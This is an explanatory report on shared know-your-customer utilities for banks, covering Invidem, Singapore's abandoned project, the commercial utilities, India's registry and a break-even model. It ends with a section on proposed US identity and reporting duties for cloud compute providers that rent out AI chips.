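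Working in several countries made it easier for Invidem to trace owners. The Danish company register covers only Danish companies, so a bank using it to trace the owners of a Danish customer can get no further than the first foreign shareholder. Invidem used registers in many countries, so it could look for that shareholder's owners itself. It would still have had trouble where the foreign register was closed or unreliable.

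When the customer's answer and the register disagreed, the register was sometimes wrong. Invidem told Finanstilsynet that the Danish register was among the most reliable it used, but that it kept finding errors there. Finanstilsynet understood that corrections were handled by back-and-forth email, which could be slow, and suggested a proper channel for them. The corrections would have been a useful by-product of the utility, since they benefit everyone who consults the register, including banks that never paid for the service.

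The bank then had to complete the file. It needed to know why the customer wanted the account and how the customer expected to use it, which no register records. For a riskier Danish company, it might also need the articles of association, the founding documents or information from the tax authority. The bank then added whatever its own country required beyond the common standard and made its own decision.

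It is hard to say how much work this left for the banks. For a low-risk company with a simple structure, the shared file might have covered nearly everything except the purpose of the account. If the customer was a group with subsidiaries in five countries and a trust at the top, the bank might still have had to do most of the difficult work. Such groups also have the most to gain from answering questions only once, which is presumably why the founders began with larger companies.

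### Guidance and enforcement

Banks can agree to record a customer's "registered address" without agreeing on how thoroughly to check it. Danish banks found this when they wrote a separate standard for private customers living in Denmark, which the industry association Finans Danmark published as a step towards a utility of its own. They deliberately started with the easiest group of customers, but the standard was still essentially a list of questions for banks to consider and some information sources they had agreed were usable. It did not explain how to carry out each step.

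Finanstilsynet thought the value of such a standard depended heavily on clear limits to what due diligence involves, and that, as the regulator, it could help by saying which sources were good enough. But it said that giving more guidance makes later supervision harder, a classic trade-off for supervisors.

If the supervisor announces that a match with the company register is enough to verify an owner, banks can stop collecting extra documents and a utility can automate the check. But a bank might then accept a company whose registered owner is a front man with no criminal record and no real part in the business. The supervisor could hardly punish the bank for following its guidance, even if the company's behavior should have made the bank suspicious. Finanstilsynet gave this as a reason for not accepting the register as the only source for most companies. It had the same concern about changes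 that a company had not yet reported, such as the sale of shares to a buyer in a tax haven.

Vague rules let the supervisor judge each case on its facts, including facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But they are expensive for banks, and they suit a utility badly, because it performs the same check thousands of times and needs to know in advance whether that check will satisfy the supervisor. If each bank guesses how much evidence is required, the most cautious bank will want more than the others, and the utility will have to collect the extra evidence for everyone or leave that bank to collect it.

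Some of the conflict disappears if the supervisor limits its guidance to narrow factual points. It can accept the register as proof of a company's number and legal form, but not of who actually controls the company. A bank that ignored strange payments would still have no defense. However, this would help Invidem only with its simplest data fields, which were probably not the ones that cost the banks most.

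Finanstilsynet proposed making the register more reliable by having lawyers and approved auditors verify companies' entries, so that banks could depend on it more widely. The Danish Business Authority, which runs the register, would have to add this function, and someone would have to decide how long a verification stayed valid. The professionals would also have to accept responsibility, and the companies would have to pay them. The last two conditions look hardest to meet, because an auditor who certifies an owner takes on much the same risk that makes banks repeat their checks, and will charge for it. But one auditor's check could serve every bank in Denmark, even without a shared utility.

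### The delays and the explanations for them

The founders missed their 2020 launch date. They were still running a pilot that year, and they moved the target to the first half of 2021. Invidem opened in September 2021. In RegTech Analyst's *Invidem launches KYC services in the Nordics*, Bornstein said the road had not been easy because the issues were "incredibly complex".

In an interview with The Paypers, she said that people sometimes discovered very late that one part of the work depended on another, and that the international side made agreements harder. She added that this had taken time at Invidem too, despite its agreed Nordic standard. Asked why attempts at utilities had fallen short, she said that countries interpreted the rules differently, which made it hard to set up an efficient standardised service.

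Finanstilsynet had reported the same difficulty before the launch and gave the two definitions as examples. This supports Bornstein's account, but the supervisor was talking to Invidem while writing the report and may have learned of the problem from the company. Neither said how many months the national differences added. Bornstein also had a reason to blame the difficulty of the task rather than poor planning by the company.

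The original date looks optimistic whatever caused the delay. Bornstein took over from an interim chief executive in March 2020, and Finextra's *Nordic KYC utility selects technology partners* reported the contracts with Encompass and iMeta the year after the banks set up the company. So Invidem was still choosing its core software in the year it was supposed to open. Even without legal disagreements, it would have had only months to install and test a system that six banks could use. The pandemic restrictions that began in the Nordic countries that March probably slowed the work too, though Bornstein did not mention them in either account.

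Supporters had pointed to three popular payment apps, Swish in Sweden, Vipps in Norway and MobilePay in Denmark, which were good evidence that Nordic banks could build something together. But each app had developed in one country, under one set of rules and one supervisor, so they were rather weak evidence that banks could do the same across borders.

### After the opening

On 19 April 2022, seven months after the opening, Constantinovici reported that Invidem had its first client from outside the founding group. The client was Indecap Fonder, a Swedish fund manager with about SEK 33 billion in nine funds. It was the seventh client in all, so the other six were evidently the owners. Indecap belonged mainly to Sweden's savings banks, and Swedbank was a large shareholder in several of those banks, so even this client was fairly close to the founding group. Seven months is a short time to sell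 a compliance service, and one outside client proves little either way.

Swedbank's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) records a 16.67 percent stake in Invidem that had cost SEK 125 million. Swedbank wrote off the whole amount in 2023. It had contributed SEK 49 million to Invidem in 2022, the first full year of operation, but only SEK 3 million in 2023.

If the other five founders contributed equally throughout, as planned, the banks put in a total of about SEK 750 million, including about SEK 294 million in 2022 and SEK 18 million in 2023. At roughly SEK 1 million per employee, the 2023 money would pay for 18 people for a year, but Bornstein had put the staff at about 40. Invidem might have covered the difference with fees or money left over from 2022, or it might have become much smaller.

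A write-down to zero means that Swedbank no longer expected to recover its investment. That is a bad sign, but a company can keep serving banks even if its shares are never worth anything, especially if its shareholders are also its customers and prefer low prices to dividends. BankID, for example, is a successful electronic ID that most Swedish adults use, but the same accounts value Swedbank's stake in the company behind it at SEK 4 million, against a cost of SEK 24 million.

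Swedbank gave no reason for the write-down in its notes and did not say whether Invidem was still operating, so Invidem's status after 2023 is unclear. Other explanations come from general commentary on KYC utilities. In January 2020, before Invidem had opened, the consultancy McKinsey blamed earlier failures on weak commitment from banks, overambitious designs and privacy concerns. Vixio called utilities useful but expensive in March 2022. These views might also apply to Invidem, but they are not evidence of why Swedbank wrote off its shares.

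McKinsey had advised involving several banks as investors from the start, because a bank's interest might otherwise fade within a year. Invidem followed this advice very closely. Joint ownership got the standard written and the service opened, but Swedbank's investment still lost value.

### Whether EU law would now settle the differences

A new Nordic utility would have an easier start in one respect, because Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from 10 July 2027, replaces much of the national legislation that Invidem had to reconcile. It sets the ownership threshold at 25 percent or more and requires banks to multiply shareholdings along each chain, then add up the results from different chains. A further rule covers chains that combine ownership with control. Under these rules, the investor in the earlier table would probably be a beneficial owner in all three rows.

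The draft standard on customer due diligence from AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, specifies individual items of data. If the final version is equally specific, the builders of a utility could take some of their data fields from the law instead of negotiating them among six banks. The standard might also ease the supervisory trade-off, since banks in Copenhagen and Stockholm would follow the same authority's rules on what counts as sufficient due diligence.

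Norway is outside the EU, so the regulation applies there only once it becomes part of the agreement that extends EU market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Until then, a Nordic standard might have to work under two sets of rules. The countries will also keep their own company registers, which differ in procedure and reliability. Rules on money laundering may not settle what a parent company is, because that is largely a matter of company and accounting law.

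Banks will still ask for more evidence from customers they consider risky, and the regulation leaves that judgment to them. Two banks could agree that the Luxembourg investor is a beneficial owner of the pump maker, yet one might accept a register extract as proof while the other asks for the share certificates.

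## Making the savings exceed the costs

A KYC utility can cost more than it saves, even when its banks agree on a standard and can lawfully share files. Singapore's banks and their regulator abandoned theirs for that reason in 2018. The following year, Bloomberg and Refinitiv, two large sellers of financial data, decided to close theirs. Whether the savings exceed the costs depends mainly on how many banks share each customer and how much of the utility's work those banks redo themselves.

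### A break-even calculation

The yearly saving on one customer, counting the banks and the utility together, is

k(cs − v) − u

where k is the number of member banks the customer uses, c is what each bank would spend on the file by itself, s is the share of that spending the utility replaces, v is what each bank spends on rechecking the utility's work, and u is what the utility spends on the file.

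In an illustrative case, a bank spends $2,000 a year on a company's file and the utility replaces half of that, so the bank saves $1,000, or $700 after it spends $300 on rechecking. The utility spends $900 a year collecting, verifying and updating the file. If the customer uses three member banks, the banks save $2,100 in total, which is $1,200 more than the utility spends. If the average customer uses only 1.2 member banks, the banks save $840 per customer, which is $60 less than the utility spends. The arrangement breaks even at about 1.3 member banks per customer (900 ÷ 700).

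Only member banks count toward k. If only one of the Swedish pump maker's five banks has joined, k is 1 and the utility loses $200 a year on the company's file. A new utility with few members loses money on most of its customers for the same reason.

The utility also has fixed costs, such as software, security, management and its connections to the banks. If these come to $22 million a year, the utility needs about 18,300 customers, each shared by three banks, to cover them. If each customer is shared by only two banks, the saving per customer falls to $500 and the utility needs 44,000 customers.

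Now suppose that fear of liability leads each bank to spend $800 on rechecking instead of $300. Each bank then saves only $200, and the arrangement loses $300 on a customer with three member banks. Growth can help a utility cover high fixed costs, but if the utility loses money on every file, growth increases its losses.

| Member banks per customer | Saving per customer if rechecking costs $300 | Saving per customer if rechecking costs $800 |
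|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −$60 | −$660 |
| 2 | $500 | −$500 |
| 3 | $1,200 | −$300 |
| 5 | $2,600 | $100 |

A commercial utility needs more customers to break even, because its only income is the fees it charges. If it charges each bank $500 per file, it collects $1,500 from three banks and keeps $600 after its own work on the file. It then needs about 36,700 customers to cover its fixed costs, twice as many as it would need if the banks' savings also counted toward those costs. A fee close to $700 would lower that number but leave the banks almost no reason to join. Bank-owned utilities can charge less, since their owners get the rest of the benefit as users.

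The calculation leaves out what customers gain, such as the hours they no longer spend on questionnaires. That saving could be worth a lot to a company with five banks. But the commercial utilities mostly let customers contribute for free, as SWIFT does, so those gains did not help pay for the service.

### Singapore's project

In July 2017 MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, disclosed that several banks were working on a joint utility. Saving money was only one of the aims. Singapore had recently expelled two private banks, BSI and Falcon, over money linked to the Malaysian state fund 1MDB. WealthBriefingAsia's *Singapore Banks, Regulator Join Forces On New KYC Venture* quotes the MAS official Chua Kim Leng as hoping the utility would raise the standard of checks at every participating bank.

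In November 2017, Ravi Menon, who ran MAS, described the design in *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*. He wanted the utility to identify customers through MyInfo (a government store of verified personal data), collect and validate their documents, and screen them against sanctions lists and blacklists. He hoped to have it in place in 2018.

This scope was much wider than that of SWIFT's registry. A utility that also screens customers replaces more of each bank's work, which raises s. But it has to connect to more of each bank's systems, and the banks have to agree on more procedures, so the fixed costs rise too.

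A year later, Menon (2018), in *Singapore FinTech*, reported good progress in harmonising the banks' processes and integrating the utility with their systems, but said that "the economics did not work out" because the proposed solution was going to cost more than it would save the banks. He acknowledged that the attempt had failed and said MAS and the banks had decided to pause. He gave no figures for the costs or the savings.

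By then banks were getting part of the benefit from MyInfo, without a utility. In an earlier pilot, MyInfo had cut the time for account applications by as much as 80 percent. By November 2018 more than 20 financial institutions were using it for over 110 digital services, and Menon considered the KYC problem for individuals largely solved. This probably weakened the case for the utility, because the work MyInfo was already saving could no longer be counted among the utility's benefits. The remaining work was checking companies, which Menon called far more complex.

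ABS, the banks' association, published its after-action report soon after the speech, and Regulation Asia covered it on 21 November 2018. IBS Intelligence's *The rise of the KYC Utility* quotes the report as finding that "overall margins at a systemic level" did not allow a viable business case within the projected term. That describes a shortfall across the banks as a whole, which they could not have fixed by dividing the costs differently. Large banks that gained could have compensated small ones that lost only if the total gains had exceeded the losses.

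McKinsey's *A KYC–AML utility* attributes the unexpectedly high costs to overambitious design. Besides setting up the utility, the banks had to move their historical data into it and integrate their own systems with it.

The cost of moving old data is easy to underestimate. Suppose eight banks each have 10,000 corporate files, and cleaning and converting a file takes an hour of work at $50. The migration then costs $4 million before the utility saves any money. The banks could instead move each file when its next review is due, but for low-risk customers that may be years away, which would also delay the savings.

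Integration accounted for more than a third of the project's costs, according to IBS Intelligence's account of the ABS report, and the banks' client-data and workflow systems were at very different stages of development. Integration costs grow with every bank that joins. In the illustrative example, suppose $8 million of the $22 million goes on connecting eight banks, at $1 million a year each. A ninth bank saves $700 on each customer it shares with existing members, because the utility has already made the file. It therefore needs about 1,430 shared customers to cover the cost of its connection. Customers that no other member has don't help, since the utility spends more on their files than the bank saves. A small bank could make the whole arrangement less profitable by joining.

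ABS also found that the parties' "widely divergent" needs made the process longer and more complicated, according to Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders' "widely divergent" needs were a challenge for halted KYC project*. To handle such differences, a utility can build a version of each step for each bank, which raises its costs, or build one version and leave the banks to do the rest, which lowers s.

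The IBS Intelligence article is by Wayne Johnson, chief executive of Encompass, which later supplied Invidem's data-gathering software. He concludes that Singapore's main mistake was an inflexible solution that was expensive to integrate, and recommends flexible technology, which his company sells. But the passages he quotes point at least as much to how the project made decisions, and better software would not have stopped the banks from asking for too much. According to the ABS report, the project gave "significant priority" to design choices that represented "a highly ambitious ideal", and more agility in weighing design against cost could have helped.

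In its question-and-answer paper, ABS said its biggest lesson was that it is difficult and expensive to bring banks together around one end-to-end solution for every type of client. It suggested starting smaller, dividing the market into segments, changing the design or finding better technology, and it invited outsiders to propose a costed business case.

Starting smaller lowers the fixed costs but also the number of customers, so it helps only if the utility picks customers with large savings. Multinationals look promising because they use many banks and their files are expensive. Suppose a multinational uses five member banks that each spend $5,000 on its file, and the utility again replaces half of that spending. If each bank spends $600 on rechecking and the utility spends $2,000 on the file, the saving is $7,500 per customer. A smaller utility with fixed costs of $6 million would need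 only 800 such customers to break even. However, complex groups also require more judgment, which a utility can't replace. If the utility replaces only 30% of the banks' spending, the saving falls to $2,500 and it needs 2,400 customers, which may be more than a small country has.

In November 2019 Menon said that MAS was "taking another crack at it", according to East & Partners' *BIS and MAS to work on centralised know-your-customer project* (2019). MAS's later platform, COSMIC, carries warnings instead of customer files, so it did not test whether a cheaper version of the 2017 design would save more than it cost.

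### The commercial utilities

The commercial utilities all managed to open, which Singapore's project did not, but most did not last.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March 2014 | Thomson Reuters launches Org ID |
| 22 May 2014 | Markit and Genpact launch their joint service, also known as kyc.com |
| May 2016 | Bloomberg launches Entity Exchange |
| 6 February 2017 | Thomson Reuters announces that it will buy Clarient |
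| 12 March 2019 | Markit's service is still running |
| Early April 2019 | Bloomberg confirms that it will close Entity Exchange |
| By 17 June 2019 | Refinitiv has decided to withdraw KYC as a Service, the successor to Org ID and Clarient |

Thomson Reuters (2014) described Org ID as a complete managed service for taking on clients, categorising their risk and screening them. The company spoke with nine regulators before the launch. Thomson Reuters' *Global Rise in Know Your Customer Scrutiny Leads to Strong Growth* (2016) reported more than 25,000 published customer profiles in April 2016. Ten months later, Thomson Reuters (2017) reported over 200,000 published KYC records and 23 client institutions.

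The number of clients Org ID handled each month is a better guide to its workload than this apparent eightfold growth in the published total. According to the same announcement, Org ID was taking on or refreshing just over 2,000 clients a month, or about 24,000 a year. At that rate it would have handled about 20,000 clients in the ten months, while the published total rose by 175,000. The company was probably counting different things, perhaps because one fund manager can have hundreds of funds, each with its own record.

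DTCC founded Clarient with Barclays, BNY Mellon, Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and State Street. The banks owned and used it, and a Goldman Sachs executive said in the 2017 announcement that they had invested significant time and expertise in it, but they still sold it. McKinsey argues that vendors' utilities fail because vendors pursue revenue from extra services and because banks with little money invested give them little attention. Clarient had neither weakness at the start, so bank ownership was evidently not enough.

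Thomson Reuters merged Clarient with Org ID and renamed the result KYC as Service. A-Team Insight's *Refinitiv Withdraws KYC as a Service Solution* reports that an executive had called the purchase of Clarient and a related data company a "growth play", and that Thomson Reuters planned to expand the service beyond London and New York. The business then became part of Refinitiv, the new name for Thomson Reuters' financial-data arm. TXF's *Refinitiv withdraws KYC as a Service solution* reported on 17 June 2019 that Refinitiv would withdraw the service, most likely late that year. This explains Clarient's long silence, which The Paypers' interviewer had asked Bornstein about.

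In its statement, Refinitiv confirmed the decision and promised an orderly closure, but gave no reason. A-Team Insight reported that the service was "believed to be suffering" from low take-up in a highly competitive market and that it had significant overhead. In the break-even calculation, too few users and high fixed costs would be enough to make a utility lose money. But A-Team Insight did not attribute this explanation to anyone, and Refinitiv did not confirm it.

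A general lack of demand is an unlikely explanation for the closure, because banks were willing to pay Refinitiv for compliance data. Refinitiv went on selling World-Check, its database for screening customers, and its verified data on companies. NeuGroup's *Bloomberg Exits KYC and the Market Moves On* (2019) cites estimates by the consultancy Burton-Taylor that the market for anti-money-laundering and KYC data was worth about $750 million and growing fast, and that Refinitiv led it with over a quarter of sales. Unlike a screening database, which is worth buying even if no other bank has it, a shared customer file needs several banks that have the same customer and will accept the same check.

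Bloomberg entered the market two years after its rivals. Its Entity Exchange had about 65 fund managers and similar investment firms at launch, according to A-Team Insight's *Bloomberg to Quit KYC Business*. Citibank supported it, and multinationals such as Coca-Cola used it. Bloomberg would not explain why it was leaving, but A-Team Insight surmised that the business was not performing well enough. Industry insiders told NeuGroup that a change of management had led to a product review, and that Bloomberg wanted to concentrate on its core products. Both explanations could be true, since a profitable product would presumably have been more likely to survive the review.

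The closures don't prove that either service could never have become profitable. Suppose a commercial utility keeps $600 per customer each year, as in the earlier example, has the same $22 million in annual fixed costs and adds 10,000 customers a year. It makes its first annual profit in year four. After three years, Entity Exchange's age when Bloomberg announced its exit, it has lost $30 million in total. After five years, Org ID's age when Refinitiv gave up, it is making an annual profit but is still $20 million behind. It recovers all its losses in year seven, assuming three member banks per customer from the first day. An owner could reasonably give up before then, particularly one with other profitable products.

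### Markit and Genpact

Markit and Genpact's joint service lasted longer. Genpact (2014) reports that Citi, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Morgan Stanley helped design the service, which at first covered banks booking trades in the United States and Britain. According to Genpact's *Six G14 Dealers Implementing Markit* (2015), BNP Paribas and UBS were also implementing it by March 2015. The report also says that 1,000 investment firms and companies had registered by then, representing more than 20,000 funds and other entities.

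These were good customers for a utility because a large fund manager trades with many banks and its funds share many of the same documents. By the end of 2015 the platform had more than 1,400 clients, and ten of the largest global banks had signed up or were negotiating contracts.

Those figures come from Markit's *Consultative Report on Correspondent Banking* (2015), a letter responding to a draft of the CPMI's report. The letter also contains some of the best evidence on how much banks recheck. Nineteen months after the launch, banks were checking the quality of up to 100 percent of the utility's data, even though the subscribing banks had accepted the standard, the contracts made the utility liable if it fell short, and KPMG audited its processes every year.

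The banks may still have saved something. "Up to" may describe only the most cautious bank, and comparing a finished file with its documents takes less time than getting those documents from the customer. Markit called the checks good business practice and expected banks to rely on the data more as they became comfortable with it. If Markit was right, v starts high and falls, and a utility may lose money on each file in its early years even if it saves money later. The letter gives no later figure to show whether the checks declined.

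Markit's biggest complaint was that customers were slow to send their documents. Even banks that fully supported the service could put only limited pressure on them, so the banks and the utility spent a lot of time on reminders. If reminders raise the utility's cost per file from $900 to $1,400, the saving per customer at three banks falls from $1,200 to $700, and the utility needs about 31,400 customers instead of 18,300 to cover its fixed costs.

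Markit also opposed changing who was liable for mistakes, warning that greater liability could make utilities prohibitively expensive. ASIFMA (2017), writing for banks and other firms in Asian capital markets, wanted regulators to let firms "conclusively rely" on a utility's data. Each had an obvious interest in its position, but the calculation suggests how they might have compromised. If better guarantees cut each bank's rechecking costs from $800 to $300, three banks save a total of $1,500. The change is worth making if the guarantees cost the utility less than $1,500, and the arrangement saves money overall if they cost less than $1,200.

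In August 2016 the service added partners for sanctions screening and risk assessment (Corporate Compliance Insights, *Kyc.com, Dow Jones, Exiger and Regulatory DataCorp Partner to Integrate Sanctions, Screening*, 2016), so it could replace more of a bank's work. *IHS Markit KYC Services leverages new technology to enhance managed services* (Chee, 2019) reports that the company, by then called IHS Markit, was using Encompass's software to collect public data automatically, which should have lowered its cost per file.

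By 2019 it was also running the service as part of Counterparty Manager, an older platform that fund managers and companies used to send documents to their banks. When the KYC service opened in 2014, Counterparty Manager already had 900 financial institutions, about 5,000 companies and more than 80 banks. Sharing a platform spreads the fixed costs over several products, an advantage SWIFT also had. This may be why Markit's service outlived Bloomberg's Entity Exchange, though Bloomberg also had a large network of existing clients and did not manage to use it in the same way.

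### How rival utilities split the customers

None of Clarient's six founding banks was among the six that were implementing Markit's service by March 2015. A fund manager that traded with Goldman Sachs and Citi might therefore have had to keep a file in each utility. The table shows how such a split affects the savings, using the original figures, with $300 of rechecking per bank.

| Banks the customer uses | Saving with one utility | Saving with two utilities |
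|---|---|---|
| 2, one in each | $500 | −$400 |
| 3, split two and one | $1,200 | $300 |
| 6, three in each | $3,300 | $2,400 |

A customer with many banks still produces a net saving, since the second file adds only $900 in costs. But the split eliminates the net saving from customers with two banks and most of it from those with three. It also doubles the fixed costs. At three banks per customer, two utilities with fixed costs of $22 million each need about 147,000 customers between them to break even, eight times as many as a single utility.

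Celent warned in January 2015 that the utilities other than SWIFT's overlapped. Markit responded to such criticism in its letter, arguing that utilities specialised in different segments and that large firms active in several segments used more than one. This is a fair description of SWIFT, which concentrated on correspondent banks. But Markit, Clarient and Bloomberg all wanted the fund managers and companies that trade with large banks, and Thomson Reuters had developed Org ID with the same kinds of firms.

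Two years later ASIFMA still counted at least four major private utilities and found that they lacked critical mass. A bank might belong to one or two while its client belonged to another. Because several utilities let fund managers join for free, some managers told their banks to get the documents from a utility the bank had not joined. The bank then had to give up the client or pay for another utility, whose standards might be lower than the bank's own.

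Free membership attracted the customers that any utility needs, but it also let them choose the utility that asked the fewest questions. ASIFMA worried that these customers would end up dictating KYC requirements to banks. A bank that doesn't trust its utility's standards will also recheck more of the files, so it pays a subscription and still does much of the work.

ASIFMA proposed that utilities give one another's members access and agree on documentation standards. It also proposed wider use of the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a single company worldwide, so that utilities could match their files. If two utilities could exchange files cheaply, only one would have to make each file, and most of the loss from the split would disappear. But the larger utility would lose the advantage that its bigger membership gives it in attracting new banks, so it would have little reason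 to agree unless regulators or its own members insisted.

Markit opposed a common set of data fields for all utilities. It argued that requirements differ too much between countries, since Hong Kong required banks to identify authorised signatories in every case and Britain and the United States did not. Markit had needed more than a year to agree on a standard for two countries with a handful of banks, and it expected a universal standard to take several years, if one was possible at all. Invidem's experience suggests that the difficulty was real. But a common standard would also have made it easier for banks to leave Markit for a competitor.

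Mergers were another way to end the split. Thomson Reuters bought its rival Clarient, and Bloomberg's exit removed a third competitor, but Refinitiv closed the combined service soon afterwards. By then banks had spent years connecting to different systems, and Markit's service was still operating. Fragmentation clearly reduced the savings, but the closure after the merger is some evidence that it was not the only problem.

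### Compulsory use and India's registry

A government can end this competition by requiring every firm to use one registry. Markit had suggested milder pressure, with banks and regulators agreeing targets for the share of clients with documents in a utility, and banks able to stop trading with clients who missed the deadline. India went much further with its Central KYC Records Registry, which opened in 2016. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must upload new customers' records, which other firms can download using the customer's identification number. The registry started with customers who were individuals, and in 2021 the central bank required firms to upload records for customers that were companies too.

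If membership is compulsory, the registry doesn't have to recruit banks. Every bank a customer uses is a member, so k is as high as it can be, and the fixed costs per customer are tiny because they are spread across a whole country. Suppose an individual's file costs a bank $5, the registry replaces 80 percent of the work, each bank spends $1 on a recheck, and the registry spends $1 per person. A person with two banks then saves the system $5 a year, so 4.4 million such people, out of India's population of about 1.4 billion, would cover fixed costs of $22 million.

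But compulsion does not make banks trust the file. Under Indian rules, a firm that downloads a record must not ask the customer for the same documents again, with several exceptions. One lets the firm ask again if it considers this necessary to verify the customer's identity or address, or to build a suitable risk profile. A nervous compliance officer can nearly always claim this exception. If both banks repeat all the work the registry was supposed to replace, v rises to $4 and the system loses $1 per customer, or $100 million a year for 100 million people. A compulsory utility can continue indefinitely with such results, although a voluntary one would lose its members.

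The quality of the records may suffer too. A bank that must upload a file gains little from doing it carefully, because the benefit goes to whichever competitor downloads it next. Commercial utilities at least had paying banks that would complain about poor records. MyInfo avoids the problem by supplying data that the government has verified. India's registry passes on what other financial firms collected, so one firm can end up relying on another's outdated address or careless check.

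In her February 2025 budget speech, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, promised a revamped registry that year and a simpler process for periodic updates. Indian newspapers reported an August 2026 start date for version 2.0, at least seven months later than she had promised. The new version's consent requirement gives customers more control but does not help banks check whether a record is accurate.

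Firms must join India's registry, so its size is even weaker evidence of savings than the size of SWIFT's membership. A better measure would be the share of downloaded records that firms accept without asking the customer for anything more. Although the registry is good evidence that a state can fill a shared database, it is weak evidence that doing so saves work, because that share has not been established for India.

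National registries also divide customer files by country, much as rival utilities divide them by provider. ASIFMA counted India's among several country-specific schemes, including those then planned in Mexico and Singapore, and warned that global companies would still have to upload different documents in every country. It also worried that a national monopoly would weaken competition and innovation. A company with three banks in India and one in each of four other countries might get a useful shared file in India, but the other four banks would each still check it separately.

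## What compute providers are asked to learn about their customers

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, but companies that rent out computing power have mostly needed to know only how a customer would pay. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked the industry what it collected before opening an account. According to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), companies replied that they had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method. Since 2024 BIS, which administers US export controls, has proposed or imposed several duties that would make compute providers behave more like banks.

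### Why governments want to know who rents chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. But a company can use a chip without owning it by sending work over the internet to a data center in another country. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese company iFlytek, which could not legally buy Nvidia's A100 chips, could still rent access to them through third parties. SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition group, faced accusations of buying banned components through intermediaries.

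Renting computing capacity through the cloud was generally lawful. BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This mattered little in 2009, but once the chips themselves were restricted, renting became a way around the restriction.

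Officials also worry about hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before anyone can trace them. Some researchers want governments to know who is training very large AI models, in case one turns out to be dangerous.

These concerns call for different information. An investigator tracing an attack needs the account holder's name and address, even if the account cost only a few dollars. Export officials need to know where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Someone worried about dangerous models needs to know how much computing a customer used and what for.

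### Where the idea came from

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers identify customers who develop the most advanced AI. The government would set a threshold of computing power, tell providers what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report, build the staff and expertise to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar.

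The threshold is the main difference from banking, where even a small company has to go through due diligence. Egan and Heim wanted to spare developers who are far from the frontier, so the scheme would not affect most customers of a cloud company. They also wanted the threshold to be "dynamic", since a fixed one would catch more and more ordinary customers as computing got cheaper.

Heim and several co-authors, including Egan, proposed a larger role for providers the next year in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Besides keeping records, providers would protect AI systems from theft, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. They argued that a provider can often tell, without reading a customer's data, whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing the work has used. Providers already have most of this information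 because they need it for billing and running their machines.

A compute provider can compare a customer's stated plans with the load on the chips, although a customer who knows this may try to disguise the load. A bank has no equally good check on what a customer says about itself, because it sees payments but has to guess what they were for.

### The January 2024 proposal

BIS published its proposal three months after President Biden ordered it to cover AI training. The proposal combined that order with one from January 2021 about hackers. It applied to American companies that provide or resell "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out servers on which customers can run their own software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the definition included virtual and managed services.

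Each provider would have needed a customer identification program, like an American bank's, for its foreign customers. In practice, it would have had to question every customer, because it couldn't tell which ones were foreign without asking.

A foreign reseller buys capacity from an American provider and rents it to others, so the provider may never learn who uses its servers. BIS wanted providers to require these resellers to verify their own customers. A provider would have had to stop supplying any reseller that refused to report its customers' large training runs. This would have made providers responsible for enforcing the rules on foreign businesses that BIS could not easily reach.

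A provider would also have had to report to the Commerce Department whenever it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. According to FedScoop, the report would have included the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address. The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models counted, and Morrison Foerster warned that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 percent of its peak speed, so a customer would need around 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach the threshold, and very few customers rent on that scale.

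Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification program by showing that they followed good practices against abuse. The exemption resembles a safe harbor, but it would have excused a provider from making the check, whereas a safe harbor protects a provider that made the check badly. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, while others hoped to use them to avoid the cost.

The bureau had received 21 comments on an earlier outline, which covered the hackers but not yet AI training. Most who addressed the costs expected them to be substantial, and several commenters doubted that the checks would work, since skilled hackers know how to get around identity verification. Others asked BIS to let providers adjust the checks to the risk, as banks do, or worried about European privacy law. BIS also proposed powers to restrict accounts linked to particular countries or people, and some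 commenters predicted that these would drive foreign customers to non-American providers. The commenters were mostly predicting costs they would bear themselves, but the point about skilled hackers is hard to dismiss, because a stolen identity and a stolen credit card can both pass a basic check.

Comments on the full proposal closed on April 29, 2024, according to an announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, removing the mandate for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The identification program rested on the separate 2021 order, so it could in principle go ahead, but it is unclear whether the Commerce Department still intends to finish it.

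A later bill suggests that no general reporting duty was in force by mid-2026. That June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said companies needed legal clarity before they could report, so providers apparently feared that existing law forbade even voluntary reports.

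### Export rules from May 2025 to November 2026

Most of the new duties have come through export controls. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's plan for a worldwide system of chip licenses. It also warned companies that they might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew the provider would train models for Chinese military purposes.

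The announcement left exporters unsure which older restrictions survived. In 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even if the chips were going to a third country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. Exporters therefore had to know where a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent were, as well as the customer's address.

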